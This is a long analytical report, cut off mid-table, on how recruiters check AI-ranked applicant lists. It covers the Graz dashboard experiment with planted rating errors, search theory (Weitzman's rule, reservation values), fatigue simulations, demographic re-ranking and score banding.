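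Participants could have returned to the top-ranked applicant for reasons other than a preference for the default. They had to rank their five choices, which required comparing the strongest applicants with each other, while one look was enough to rule out an applicant who lacked a required degree. The dashboard was right about seven of the ten applicants, so the strongest were mostly near the top. A careful, unbiased participant would therefore have gone back to the top of the list more often than to the bottom.

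People may also have used the first profile to learn how the dashboard worked, by clicking through its charts and trying the chat page. The fall from 36 to 20 in the second task fits this explanation, but everyone did the marketing task first, so the different job or applicants could equally explain it. An overrated applicant near the top might also attract repeated visits from people who noticed that something was wrong, in which case the extra views would be a sign of checking rather than overreliance.

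A control group with a randomly ordered list would have helped to separate these explanations. But every participant saw the AI's ranking, so the experiment can't establish how much of the attention to the top of the list was due to the ranking. Fabris and colleagues varied list order in a controlled experiment but recorded only whom people shortlisted.

Attention is also an indirect measure of overreliance. A more direct one is available from the sample of 60, because Thalmann and colleagues counted how many of the planted errors people caught:

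| Errors caught | Participants, first task | Participants, second task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 15 | 16 |
| 3 | 31 | 33 |

The 60 participants faced 180 wrong ratings in each task, three each. They missed 50 in the first task (28%) and 41 in the second (23%). These miss rates correspond to the simple measure of overreliance. Participants did considerably better than someone choosing five applicants at random, who would miss about half of the errors. About half of the participants caught all three.

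### Even search went with better choices

Malin and colleagues then tested whether people who searched more evenly chose better. They excluded the 31 paths with no detailed search and ran a regression on the other 155, controlling for gender, instructions and score format. The coefficient for coverage was −1.039 (p = 0.004), so selection quality was lower when people spread their views less evenly.

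If the coverage measure uses shares, the regression predicts that Felix's selection quality will be about 0.1 lower than Emma's, or half a suitable applicant out of five. Felix is an extreme case, though, because he ignored half the applicants. The model explained 11% of the variation in selection quality. It also treated the 155 paths as independent, although they came from only 80 people. Someone who searches carefully in one task will probably do so in the other, so the p-value may understate the uncertainty.

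The researchers also asked whether even search goes with better choices because it involves looking at more information. A mediation analysis splits the association into a part that runs through a third variable, in this case the number of level 2 views, and a part that remains:

−1.039 = −0.744 (direct) + −0.295 (through level 2 views)

Level 2 views mediated about 28% of the association. The 95% confidence interval for this indirect effect was wide (−0.618 to −0.076) but excluded zero. Each additional level 2 view was associated with an increase of about 0.001 in selection quality. At that rate, a participant would need about 200 more views to make one more correct choice, and nobody in the sample of 60 viewed more than 164 pages in a task. The number of views by itself evidently matters little once someone has opened the relevant pages.

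Kupfer and colleagues found a stronger relationship when they correlated the number of pages opened with the number of correct choices. The correlation was 0.42 in the first task and 0.36 in the second for level 2 profiles, and 0.49 and 0.34 for the detail charts. This analysis included people who had opened nothing. Nearly everyone else opened almost all the profiles, so the profile correlations mainly reflect the difference between people who looked at profiles and people who did not.

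None of these results shows that a fuller search caused better choices, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to search more or less. Participants who care about the task will probably open more pages, but they will also read the job description more closely and think harder about each applicant, so motivation could produce both the fuller search and the better choices. Kupfer and colleagues measured conscientiousness and report that controlling for it made no difference, which weakens this explanation somewhat. But a short personality questionnaire does not measure temporary influences on motivation, such as being in a hurry on the day of the study.

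A causal effect is still very likely for people who never left level 1, because they could not use the information about the missing requirements and the unrecognised degree, which was on level 2. It is much less clear that people who had already opened all ten profiles would have gained from viewing them more evenly.

### Why the chat transcripts did not help

Views of level 3 had no significant relationship with selection quality in the regression (p = 0.496). This surprised Malin and colleagues, who had expected more information to lead to better decisions. They suggest that participants may have been short of time, been overwhelmed by the detail or considered the transcripts less important.

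A simpler explanation is that the transcripts had little to do with the planted errors. They contained answers to personality questions, whereas the errors concerned an essential requirement and an academic title. A participant who had found all three errors on level 2 had nothing left to find on level 3. Participants also opened only about two of the ten transcripts per task on average, which leaves little variation for a statistical analysis. In the second task, Kupfer and colleagues found weak positive correlations between correct choices and both level 3 clicks (0.23) and transcripts opened (0.22), but they again included the people who had opened nothing.

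Malin and colleagues conclude that people need data with some processing, such as the level 2 summaries, to choose well. The experiment can't support this as a general rule. If the software had misread one of the chatbot answers, people could have discovered the error only in the transcript, and level 3 might have been the most useful.

### Warning people about errors

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three instructions. The control group read only how the dashboard worked. The error-warning group also read how the AI calculated the ratings, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check all relevant information before deciding. The responsibility group read that Article 22 of the GDPR obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons.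 The researchers did not ask for these reasons.

Both instructions had some effect on the reasons people gave for checking the ratings. On a five-point scale, the warned group agreed more than the others that they had checked because errors might occur (4.03, versus 3.00 in each of the other groups). The responsibility group agreed more that they had checked because they felt responsible (3.50, versus 2.70 in the warned group and 2.64 in the control group).

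The click records and choices differed much less:

| Average per participant (first task / second task) | Control | Error warning | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles opened, of 10 | 7.4 / 8.3 | 8.1 / 8.6 | 7.4 / 8.2 |
| Detail charts opened, of 30 | 8.3 / 8.4 | 15.2 / 14.8 | 10.5 / 9.9 |
| Chat transcripts opened, of 10 | 1.4 / 1.2 | 2.8 / 2.3 | 1.7 / 1.8 |
| Correct choices, of 5 | 4.10 / 4.46 | 4.39 / 4.39 | 4.16 / 4.19 |

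The warned group opened significantly more detail charts than the control group in the first task. In the second task, they opened significantly more transcripts, clicked more often on level 3 and spent longer there. These four differences were the only significant ones in 18 comparisons (three measures on three kinds of page in two tasks), and the three from the second task measure the same behaviour in different ways. Kupfer and colleagues describe a tendency towards more checking on every indicator, but the warned group spent less time on the profiles in both tasks, including 121 seconds in the first compared with the control group's 234. Overall, the warning appears to have made people open more of the detailed pages.

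The warning did not significantly change the number of correct choices. The experiment could have detected only a large benefit, so this result doesn't show that warnings are useless. With about 30 people per group, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.7 standard deviations, or about 0.6 correct choices here. In the second task, the control group averaged 4.46 correct choices out of 5, so even a perfect warning could have added only 0.54.

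In the first task, the warned group opened about seven more detail charts than the control group. If the correlation between charts opened and correct choices were entirely causal, this would add about a quarter of a correct choice, close to the actual difference of 0.29. In the second task, the warned group opened about six more charts but chose slightly worse than the control group. The results are compatible with a small benefit or none.

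Two other analyses look more favourable to the warning. In the regression by Malin and colleagues, warned participants scored 0.054 higher on selection quality than the control group, or about a quarter of an applicant. That analysis leaves out everyone who did no detailed search. Since the warning could have affected who searched, the remaining groups are no longer properly randomised. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for the number of level 2 views.

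Thalmann and colleagues also found that the warned group performed better, averaging 16.6 out of 20 over both tasks, against 13.0 for the control group. Their score counted the order of the chosen applicants as well as the selection. Including the order leaves more room for improvement, so this score may have shown a benefit that the simple count missed. The difference might also have been partly luck and shrunk in the larger sample. The later papers do not report the same score for all 93 participants, so the question remains open.

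The warned participants rated their own performance higher, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72 in the control group. Two of the four questions asked participants whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the ratings without checking. People who had opened more pages would truthfully rate themselves higher on those questions, even if their choices were no better, so the higher self-ratings don't show that the warning made them overconfident.

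### Telling people they are responsible

The responsibility instruction did not significantly change checking or correct choices in the full sample. Kupfer and colleagues offer two explanations. Earlier research suggests that people perform better when they have to answer for how they reach a decision, but not when they have to answer for its outcome. Participants in a laboratory also expect the researchers to evaluate them, so the control group may already have felt responsible.

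In the sample of 60, the responsibility group scored higher than the control group on Thalmann and colleagues' measure of checking. The measure adds up seconds spent, pages opened and total page views, then divides by 100. Seconds make up more than four-fifths of the score on average, so the higher score mainly shows that the responsibility group spent longer on the tasks. Participants in that group may have spent the extra time rereading the overview rather than opening profiles.

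Malin and colleagues report that neither instruction had a "moderating effect", meaning that the relationship between even search and selection quality was not stronger or weaker in any of the groups. An instruction could make everyone search more and choose better without changing that relationship, so this result doesn't show whether the instructions worked.

### One score or three

On level 1, half the participants saw a single matching score for each applicant, given as a percentage. The other half saw separate five-point ratings for education, abilities and personality. Kupfer and colleagues expected the single score to encourage people to accept the ranking without checking.

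People with the single score spent less time on level 1 than people with three ratings. They spent 106 seconds there in the first task, compared with 181 for the other group, and 63 compared with 106 in the second. On the other levels, the two groups did not differ significantly in time, clicks or pages opened. They chose about equally well, averaging 4.17 correct choices with the single score and 4.28 with three ratings in the first task, and 4.26 and 4.43 in the second.

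Kupfer and colleagues infer that people moved on quickly to the profiles because the single score gave them too little information, and recommend avoiding highly aggregated data. They acknowledge that people may have spent less time on level 1 because it contained less to read (ten numbers rather than thirty). The single score did not make people check less or choose significantly worse, so the experiment gives no reason to avoid it for the sake of selection quality, and an employer could just as well conclude that it saves time.

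There may be other reasons to avoid a single score. The designers left it out of their first version because they thought a decision based on a score would not count as meaningful human intervention under the GDPR. In the sample of 60, participants who saw the single score also rated the selection procedure less fair, at 23.2 out of 35 compared with 26.0 for those who didn't see it.

### How far the results apply to recruiters

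Anyone who opened the profiles could find the planted errors relatively easily, and every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five. Kupfer and colleagues note that relying on the dashboard might have harmful effects only with more applicants and a heavier workload. With longer lists, recruiters would also have to decide which profiles to leave unread, a trade-off this experiment largely removed.

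Kupfer and colleagues expect experienced recruiters to rely less on the system because they have more confidence in their own judgement. Malin and colleagues, however, expect recruiters to be more biased than the students, citing research in which experienced people were more prone to status quo bias. Both predictions could be true if experienced recruiters distrust the software but stick to their usual ways of working. The experiment can't test either prediction because only ten participants had any experience in human resources.

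### The design changes the researchers propose

Malin and colleagues recommend changing the dashboard rather than relying on instructions. They mainly propose replacing the ranked list with an unranked set of preferred applicants, or showing the applicants in random order. They also suggest side-by-side charts, prompts to look for further information, feedback on how much people have checked, and regularly switching off the AI's recommendations. Kupfer and colleagues propose repeating the warnings regularly and planting errors in the system, which then points out any the user misses.

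The Graz researchers tested none of these changes. Malin and colleagues are confident that random order would reduce status quo bias, but they base this on finding that people paid uneven attention to a ranked list. Without a randomly ordered list for comparison, they cannot know how uneven attention would have been without the ranking.

The click records suggest where some of the proposals could fall short. If the list had been randomly ordered, the 13 people who opened no profiles in either task could still have picked the five applicants with the highest scores, and the dashboard let them sort applicants by score. An unranked set of preferred applicants would remove the difference between rank 1 and rank 5, but it might still leave out the applicant with the unrecognised degree.

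Feedback on checking would need to distinguish useful checks from other clicks. If the dashboard rewarded every click equally, participants could get better feedback by opening chat transcripts, which had no clear relationship with better choices in these tasks. Planting errors is a problem outside the laboratory because a deliberately wrong rating could keep a real applicant from getting an interview, so an employer would have to use fictitious applicants or limit the exercise to training.

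## When a fuller search improves the choice

In the Graz experiment, people who searched more evenly chose better, but opening all ten profiles took them little time. For a recruiter with 200 applications, the time adds up, and at some point the next profile is no longer worth opening. Economists have a standard method for finding that point.

### Weitzman's rule

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes a person searching through closed boxes, each containing a prize. The searcher knows how likely each possible value of a prize is, but must pay a fee to open a box and see what it holds. At the end, the searcher keeps the best prize found. In hiring, each box is an applicant's profile, the fee is the time needed to read the profile, and the prize is the applicant's suitability.

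Every unopened box has a reservation value z, at which the average gain from opening the box equals the fee:

c = E[max(v − z, 0)]

Here c is the fee, v is the value of the prize, and E means the average over the prize's possible values. A searcher who already holds a prize worth exactly z breaks even on average by opening the box. Weitzman proved that the best strategy is to open the boxes in descending order of z and stop once the best prize found exceeds the z of every unopened box.

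Sometimes this means starting with a box that is worth less on average. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and has a 20% chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. Alpha is cheaper, less risky and saves more on average (77.5 compared with 48). *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) leaves out the development delays in the original example and gives reservation values of 70 for alpha and 140 for omega. The company should therefore develop omega first, which yields 78 on average after costs, compared with 75 for starting with alpha. Starting with omega is better because the company can skip alpha if omega succeeds, whereas if it developed alpha first, omega would still be worth trying whatever alpha saved.

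Only the upper end of the possible values affects the search order. If a failed omega saved 50 instead of nothing, its reservation value would stay the same, because the company would still try alpha. Likewise, when the AI is unsure about an applicant, it can be worth opening their file early because they might be excellent, however poor they might otherwise be.

### Is the next profile worth opening?

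Suppose the best applicant Greta has read so far is worth 70 points on some scale of suitability, and the AI's score suggests that the next one is worth 60. The next applicant is probably worse, but Greta gains if the AI is wrong and the applicant is worth more than 70. If the AI's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average gain is:

gain = σ × [φ(d) − d × Φ(−d)], where d = (70 − 60) / σ

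φ(d) is the height of the standard normal curve at d, and Φ(−d) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds d. The expression in brackets comes from Ma (2026), in *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User*, a mathematical model of someone reading a ranked list.

- If σ is 10, then d = 1 and the gain is 10 × (0.2420 − 1 × 0.1587) = 0.83 points.
- If σ is 20, then d = 0.5 and the gain is 20 × (0.3521 − 0.5 × 0.3085) = 3.96 points.

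Suppose Greta would give up two points of suitability to save the time it takes to read a profile, and her best applicant so far is at 70. The next applicant's reservation value is about 78 if σ is 20 and about 65 if σ is 10, so she should open the profile in the first case but not in the second.

If Greta believes that σ is 10 when it is really 20, she stops too early and settles for 70 when it would be worth opening another profile. But if σ really is 10, she is right to stop. A manager who sees in the log that Greta opened only a few profiles needs to know how accurate the AI is to tell whether she trusted it too much.

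A list in order of expected suitability is also the right order for opening profiles if the AI is equally unsure about everyone and all profiles take equally long to read. Diehl and Zauberman (2005) note in *Searching Ordered Sets* that best-to-worst orders maximise the expected value of search. The best order for opening profiles differs from the suitability order when the AI is much surer about some applicants than others. With the same reading cost, an applicant with an expected value of 65 and a σ of 5 has a reservation value of 65, while an applicant with an expected value of 60 and a σ of 20 has a reservation value of 78, so Greta should open the second applicant's profile first.

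### The cost of misjudging the AI's accuracy

Trusting an AI too much can do more harm than trusting it too little. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks an AI-written draft for one serious error. In its example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it loses 600 minutes later. Checking is worthwhile if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error.

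Suppose the AI errs in about 10% of drafts. A worker who believes the rate is ten times lower spends about 12 fewer minutes on each draft, but the harm from the extra missed errors outweighs that saving by the equivalent of 33.5 minutes. A worker who believes the rate is ten times higher loses only 7 minutes. These figures depend on Lijo's assumptions about how quickly people find errors. Lijo also ran an experiment, using AI models rather than people as reviewers. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the models checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and missed an error in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate.

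Even a perfectly rational recruiter can miss an AI's ranking mistakes. In Ma's model, people don't know in advance how good the list is, and they learn about the remaining items from each one they open. They stop when the best item they have found stands out far enough from what they expect of the rest. Greta would keep looking after a mediocre first applicant but stop after an excellent one. She might also stop after a very poor one, because it suggests that the whole pool is weak and that she would do better to advertise the job again.

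If the ranking is informative enough, the model predicts that people will open the first item and stop, whatever they find there. Ma calls this the "trust" regime. In a click log, this behavior would be hard to distinguish from automation bias. Ma also points out that people open fewer low-ranked items as a ranking becomes more informative, so the developer gets less evidence about its remaining mistakes.

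### When the recruiter can shortlist someone unopened

Weitzman's searcher must open a box before keeping its prize, but a recruiter can usually shortlist an applicant without opening the profile. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg (2019), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, give the similar example of an employer who may skip the interview when the evidence about a candidate is strong enough. When opening a box is optional, ranking the boxes by a simple index no longer gives the best strategy, because the right box to open next can depend on what the searcher found in the last one. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg prove that a searcher who decides in advance which boxes to open, and in what order, can still achieve at least 63% of the best possible result.

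If Greta already plans to shortlist an applicant, opening the profile helps only if it might change her mind. In *Pandora's Rules in the Laboratory*, Lykopoulos, Voucharas and Xefteris tested whether people take this into account when deciding whether to open a box. Sixty participants each played 100 rounds with two boxes. The risky box had a 25% chance of containing 100 coins, and the safe box had a 50% chance of containing a smaller amount. Participants knew this smaller amount, which varied between 41 and 99 coins. Opening a box cost 20 coins.

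Half the participants could keep only a box they had opened. For a box that is worth either R, with probability p, or nothing, Weitzman's equation gives a reservation value of z = R − c/p, where c is the fee for opening it. The risky box's reservation value is 100 − 20/0.25 = 20, and the safe box's is its possible prize minus 40. These participants should open the risky box first when the safe prize is below 60, which is about a third of the time. The other participants had to open one box but could then take the second unopened. They should always open the risky box first, because if it is empty they can take the safe one without paying another fee.

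Participants opened the risky box first in 31% of rounds when they could keep only a box they had opened, and in 76% when they could take the other box unopened. This shift is in the direction the theory predicts, but in the second condition they still opened the wrong box first about a quarter of the time. Unlike recruiters, they also knew the exact odds.

### When one profile reveals errors in others

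Weitzman also assumes that opening one box reveals nothing about the contents of the others. AI errors often break this assumption, because software that misreads one application will probably misread similar ones. If Greta discovers that the AI failed to recognise one applicant's "Magister" degree, she has a reason to open the profiles of other applicants with the same degree, wherever they are in the list.

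Weitzman thought it plausible that people should open a box earlier if its value is closely related to the values of other boxes, but he expected this to be hard to turn into a simple rule. *Space Exploration* (2026) models search among similar options. In its model, people may first open an option that helps them learn where to look next, even if it isn't the most appealing. They may also stop early because the remaining options resemble those they have already seen, rather than because searching is costly.

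### The best six or the first six good enough

Greta is looking for a single best applicant, but employers often need several people who meet a standard. Alvarez and colleagues worked with the hiring department of a large European company, where staff narrowed pools of hundreds of applicants to a smaller set and aimed to spend about a minute on each applicant. Some read the whole pool and others only part of it. Staff chose the reading order from the software's options, such as by last name.

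Alvarez and colleagues model the two practices as two problems. In the best-k problem, the recruiter scores every applicant and selects the k highest. In the good-k problem, the recruiter reads down the list and selects the first k applicants who reach a minimum score. This resembles Weitzman's rule for identical boxes, under which the searcher stops at the first prize above the boxes' common reservation value. The order of the list doesn't affect a consistent recruiter who solves the best-k problem, but it can change who is selected in the good-k problem, because the recruiter may stop before reaching a good applicant near the end.

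They then add fatigue by having the recruiter give each applicant the true score plus an error that grows with the number already read. In one version, the errors can make scores too high or too low. In the other, the recruiter becomes steadily harsher.

In most of the simulations, the recruiter selected six of 120 applicants, including at least three from a group that made up a fifth of the pool. Alvarez and colleagues ran each setting 10,000 times and compared the total true score of the selected applicants with that of the best possible six.

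When the order was random and the recruiter didn't tire, choosing the first six applicants who were good enough came close to the best possible total if the minimum score was high and strong applicants were rare. If strong applicants were common, the total was still high, but the six chosen were usually not the best six. The loss was smaller when the order reflected suitability. Even when the two were moderately correlated (0.5 in absolute value), the first six who were good enough were nearly as good as the best six, and with a perfect order they were the best six.

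Reading every application could make the selection worse if the recruiter grew tired. In the pool with few strong applicants, a tiring recruiter who read all 120 applications chose worse than one who stopped after finding six applicants above a fairly high minimum (at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1). When strong applicants were common, fatigue made little difference to the recruiter who stopped early.

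This is an argument against telling recruiters to read every profile, but its strength depends on how quickly people tire. In the version with errors in both directions, the standard deviation of the error grows by 0.005 with each applicant after the first. By the 120th applicant it is about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the recruiter is almost guessing. Alvarez and colleagues chose this rate rather than measuring it, and their model doesn't let the recruiter take breaks.

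The simulations may also make imperfect rankings look safer than they are, because their rankings place applicants too high or too low at random. A real system might rank everyone with a certain foreign degree too low, and a recruiter who stopped early would miss all of them.

### Relevant information matters more than the amount

A recruiter must also decide what to read about each applicant. Psychologists distinguish two ways of searching. In compensatory search, people look at most of the information about every option and combine it, so a strength can make up for a weakness. In non-compensatory search, they use a few key attributes to narrow the options quickly. For example, a recruiter might rule out everyone without a nursing licence, then compare the experience of the remaining applicants.

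Non-compensatory search saves time and suits essential requirements, since experience cannot replace a required licence. But it is sensitive to errors in the fields it uses. If the software fails to read a scanned licence, a filter on that field removes the applicant, while a compensatory score might drop by a few points.

Patrick, Steele and Spencer (2013), in *Decision Making Processes and Outcomes*, compared how much information people opened with how relevant it was. They asked 176 adults aged 18 to 93 to choose cars for a college student and for a professional couple. For each choice, participants could open up to 64 pieces of information one at a time, covering eight features of eight cars. An expert panel had ranked the cars and decided which features mattered most, such as price, reliability and fuel economy for the student. Six of the 64 pieces counted as especially relevant.

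On average, participants opened 42% of all the information and 51% of the relevant pieces. The quality of the choice correlated at 0.53 with the share of relevant pieces opened, but at only 0.20 with the total amount opened. After accounting for age, gender, experience, working memory, search strategy and the total amount opened, the share of relevant pieces opened explained another 16.6% of the variation in quality. How strongly people relied on non-compensatory search had no significant effect.

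Patrick and colleagues describe opening more information as contributing to better choices, but its coefficient in their final regression is negative (−3.16, p < 0.05). This means that among people who had opened the same share of the relevant pieces, those who opened more in total made slightly worse choices. People who opened more also tended to see more of the relevant pieces, so the negative coefficient doesn't mean that opening more is generally harmful.

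The advantage of relevance may be partly due to how Patrick and colleagues measured it. Two of the eight cars were clearly superior and three features mattered most, so the six relevant pieces of information were apparently those three features of the two best cars. Someone who already preferred one of the best cars might open more information about it, and the preference would then explain the search. The study also involved no AI. Still, its results agree with those from Graz, where opening more chat transcripts had no clear benefit because the planted errors were elsewhere.

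People may need help to search selectively. Sanjurjo (2017) compared how people search among options with several attributes with a partial account of the best way to do it, and found that they look too deeply into one option before moving on. In hiring, this could mean reading one CV from start to finish when it would be more useful to check a single requirement across 20 applicants.

### Directing search to errors that would change the choice

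Opening a profile is most valuable when the AI may well be wrong and its error would change who gets selected. To make a shortlist of five, an applicant has to beat the weakest of the five. Suppose the weakest applicant on Greta's provisional shortlist is worth 70 points, and she has another applicant worth 70 in reserve. Reading each profile still takes time worth two points to her.

| Unopened applicant | AI's score | Possible error | Average gain from opening | Worth opening? |
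|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1, already shortlisted | 95 | σ = 10 | 0.02 | no |
| Rank 6 | 68 | σ = 5 | 1.15 | no |
| Rank 20, unusual career | 60 | σ = 20 | 3.96 | yes |
| Rank 80 | 45 | σ = 10 | 0.02 | no |
| Rank 140, unreadable certificate | 40 | 20% chance of being worth 90 | 4.00 | yes |

Greta should open the profiles at ranks 20 and 140 and skip the one at rank 6. The top applicant's score could be several points off without changing the shortlist. The applicant at rank 140 has a one in five chance of beating the weakest shortlisted applicant by 20 points, so opening that profile is worth 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average.

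She can do this only if the dashboard shows her which certificate the software failed to read. If she knew only that one of 100 low-ranked applicants was worth 90, opening one of their profiles at random would gain her 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 points on average, far too little to justify the effort. Flagging the unreadable certificate makes the search worthwhile without requiring her to read more profiles. For less specific doubts, the designer could show how uncertain each applicant's rank is.

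The designer can also make checking quicker. In Lijo's model, when the AI improves, a worker who judges its error rate correctly checks less, so the same share of errors gets through. This continues until the AI is so accurate that checking is no longer worth the effort. But making errors easier to find lowers the share that gets through. Greta's dashboard could link the flag directly to the scanned certificate, so she doesn't have to look for it in the full application.

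Flags can't reveal errors that the software doesn't recognise as possible, such as a degree title it misreads with complete confidence. Someone has to open some low-ranked profiles at random to find these. Lijo calculates that it takes about 300 checked cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, which is more applications than Greta's vacancy received. An employer would therefore have to combine random checks from many vacancies. The average gain for any one vacancy may be too small to justify a recruiter's time, so the employer would have to set aside time for these checks.

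## Alternatives to a single ranked list

A common guideline for software that offers several options is to put the most likely one first and preselect it. This works well when a wrong suggestion does little harm and the user notices it at once, as when a phone suggests the next word. In hiring, the recruiter may never find out that a preselected applicant was the wrong choice, and preselection adds the influence of a default to that of being listed first. The guideline is also meant for users who want one answer, but a recruiter has to compare several people and catch the software's mistakes.

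The Graz researchers proposed random order and unranked sets instead, without testing them. Other designs keep some of the AI's ranking and hide the rest:

| Alternative | What the recruiter sees | What the display hides |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | all applicants, shuffled | whom the AI prefers |
| Demographic re-ranking | a ranked list with some applicants moved up | the AI's original order |
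| Score bands | groups of applicants with similar scores | differences within a group |
| Unranked shortlist | a few applicants in no order | the order within the shortlist, and everyone outside it |
| Calibrated shortlist | enough applicants to include a set number of suitable ones | everyone below the cut-off |
| Expected rank | a ranked list, plus a table of applicants the AI is unsure about | the AI's single best guess for each applicant |
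| User-built shortlist | the full list, plus a space for saved applicants | nothing |

### Random order

If the software shuffles 200 applicants, the recruiter will probably still open the names near the top more often, but the applicants who benefit will be random. Shuffling also removes the AI's recommendation and the implied default if the screen shows no scores.

Shuffling profiles can make strong applicants take longer to find. A recruiter who reads the first 20 of 200 shuffled profiles has a 10% chance of seeing any given applicant and will see, on average, 0.5 of the five best. If an AI had ranked all five in its top 20, the recruiter would have seen them all by reading the same number of profiles. Shuffling makes more sense when the recruiter can read the whole list, or among applicants whose scores hardly differ.

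A search of preprints found no hiring experiment that compared an AI-ranked list with the same applicants shown unranked. The search did not cover every journal, so one may exist. The closest experiment is *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2020), which used profiles from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. In it, 1,079 people in the United States acted as employers. For each of three jobs, they saw ten candidates on one screen and picked four in order of preference.

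Each list had seven men and three women. Some participants saw TaskRabbit's own order, some a random order, and some an order that the researchers had adjusted for gender balance. (Others saw the same profiles with the genders swapped.) The table gives the percentage of women among the participants' choices:

| Job | First choice: TaskRabbit / random / re-ranked | All four choices: TaskRabbit / random / re-ranked |
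|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3 / 22.0 / 27.7 | 23.3 / 27.3 / 28.5 |
| Event staffing | 15.6 / 22.3 / 28.7 | 29.9 / 30.5 / 32.4 |
| Shopping | 20.7 / 24.5 / 27.8 | 28.5 / 31.3 / 32.9 |

TaskRabbit had ranked eight of the nine women in the bottom half of their lists, so shuffling was likely to help them. It did, but much more with first choices than with all four choices combined. Someone who has to pick four people out of ten will look some way down the list whatever its order.

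Sühr and colleagues also estimated the effect of rank with the displayed qualifications held fixed. In the simpler of their regression models, ranking one standard deviation lower (about three places) halved a candidate's odds of being the first choice and cut the odds of being among the four chosen by about a fifth. The list fit on the screen without scrolling, so the effort of scrolling can't be the only reason people favour the top.

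Sühr and colleagues told all participants, including those who saw the random order, that a computer algorithm had ranked the candidates, partly by how likely they were to complete the task successfully. People who saw the shuffled list therefore had a reason to trust its order. The experiment shows who gains when the order changes, but not how people search when they know that there is no ranking. It also can't show whether they choose better, because the researchers had no independent measure of who the best candidates were.

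### Re-ranking for demographic balance

The re-ranked lists in the same experiment came from Det-Greedy, an algorithm its developers had tested on LinkedIn. It fills the list from the top, choosing the highest-scoring candidate who keeps each group's share of the places filled so far within set limits. Sühr and colleagues set the target for women at 42%, their share of workers on TaskRabbit. With only three women in each list, this put them at ranks 2, 4 and 6.

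Compared with TaskRabbit's order, re-ranking raised women's share of first choices by 7 to 17 percentage points. Random order produced between half and two-thirds of that increase. Across all four choices, women's share was less than two points higher with re-ranking than with random order in every job. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from undoing the original order.

The effect also depended on the candidates. In one set of profiles, the women had completed far fewer tasks than most of the men, and re-ranking raised their share of the four choices for moving assistance only from 16.5% to 18.4%. In another, hardly anyone had completed any tasks, and the women's share rose from 11.9% to 21.6%. In the third, the women were at least as well qualified as the men and already did well. Sühr and colleagues conclude that re-ranking makes little difference in such a case. That is true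 of the four choices together, but an employer with one vacancy needs only the first choice, and the women's share of first choices for moving assistance rose from 24.6% to 60.7%, the largest change in the experiment.

The women made up 30% of each list, but even when they were near the top, they received slightly less than 30% of first choices. Fabris and colleagues likewise found that giving one group extra exposure roughly equalized outcomes rather than reversing the gap.

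Re-ranking changes which applicants benefit when a recruiter searches little, but it does not make the recruiter search more. It corrects the AI's mistakes only where they vary by group. An applicant at rank 140 with an unreadable certificate moves up only if they belong to the group that the algorithm promotes.

The method also carries legal risk in the United States. According to the course notes *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 outlawed within-group norming, in which an employer scores applicants relative to their own demographic group. Moving applicants up a list because of their group differs from adjusting their scores, but an employer would need legal advice on whether that difference matters.

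### Score bands

In 1991, personnel psychologists proposed that employers treat everyone within a certain distance of the top score as equally qualified and choose among them on other grounds, such as experience or diversity, instead of hiring strictly from the top score down. Aguinis, Cortina and Goldberg (1998) explain in *A New Procedure for Computing Equivalence Bands in Personnel Selection* that no test measures people perfectly, so a small difference between two scores may be measurement error.

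The usual width of a band is 1.96 times the standard error of the difference between two scores. Igou (2018), in *Adverse Impact and Utility*, writes out the calculation:

band width = 1.96 × s × √(1 − r) × √2

Here, s is the standard deviation of the scores and r is the test's reliability, which is how consistently it measures on a scale from 0 to 1. The term s × √(1 − r) is the typical error in one score. Multiplying it by √2 gives the typical error in the difference between two scores, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence.

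With a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is 10 × √0.1 × √2 = 4.47, and the band is 1.96 × 4.47 = 8.8 points wide. If the top score is 92, the band reaches down to 83.2, so the employer does not distinguish between scores of 92 and 84. With a fixed band, the employer selects everyone in the band before moving to the next one. With a sliding band, the employer recalculates the limits from the highest remaining score each time the top scorer leaves the list.

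Failing to distinguish two scores does not show that they are equal. If abilities and errors follow normal distributions, the applicant with 92 has about a 95% chance of being better than the applicant with 84 at whatever the test measures. Placing both in the same band discards that information. The band's lower edge also separates 84 from 83, even though those scores differ by only one point.

The psychologist Frank Schmidt called banding "fatally flawed logically" for this reason. *Evaluating the Logical Critique of Banding* accepts that the inconsistency is real but replies that many other measurement and decision systems share it. An exam pass mark has the same problem. The reply is fair, but it shows only that banding is no worse than other cut-offs. Gasperson, in a study at East Carolina University, also objects that the usual formula for the measurement error is wrong.

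An AI's prediction error may call for a much wider band than one based on reliability. Reliability measures consistency, and a program that always gives the same CV the same score is perfectly consistent. If an employer estimated reliability by scoring each CV twice, r would be 1 and the band would have no width, however badly the scores predicted job performance.

Aguinis and colleagues therefore start from performance. They first work out how far apart two performance ratings must be to count as different, then use the relationship between test scores and ratings to convert that distance into test points. If both scales have the same standard deviation, the width is:

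band width = C × s × √(1 − r of the ratings) × √2 / (correlation between scores and ratings)

C is again the confidence multiplier. Aguinis and colleagues prefer 1.00 over 1.96, but the table uses 1.96 throughout so that the widths are comparable. The table assumes 200 applicants whose scores are normally distributed with a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 10, and a top score of 92.

| Basis for the band | Width in points | Applicants in the top band |
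|---|---|---|
| Test reliability of 0.9 | 8.8 | about 7 |
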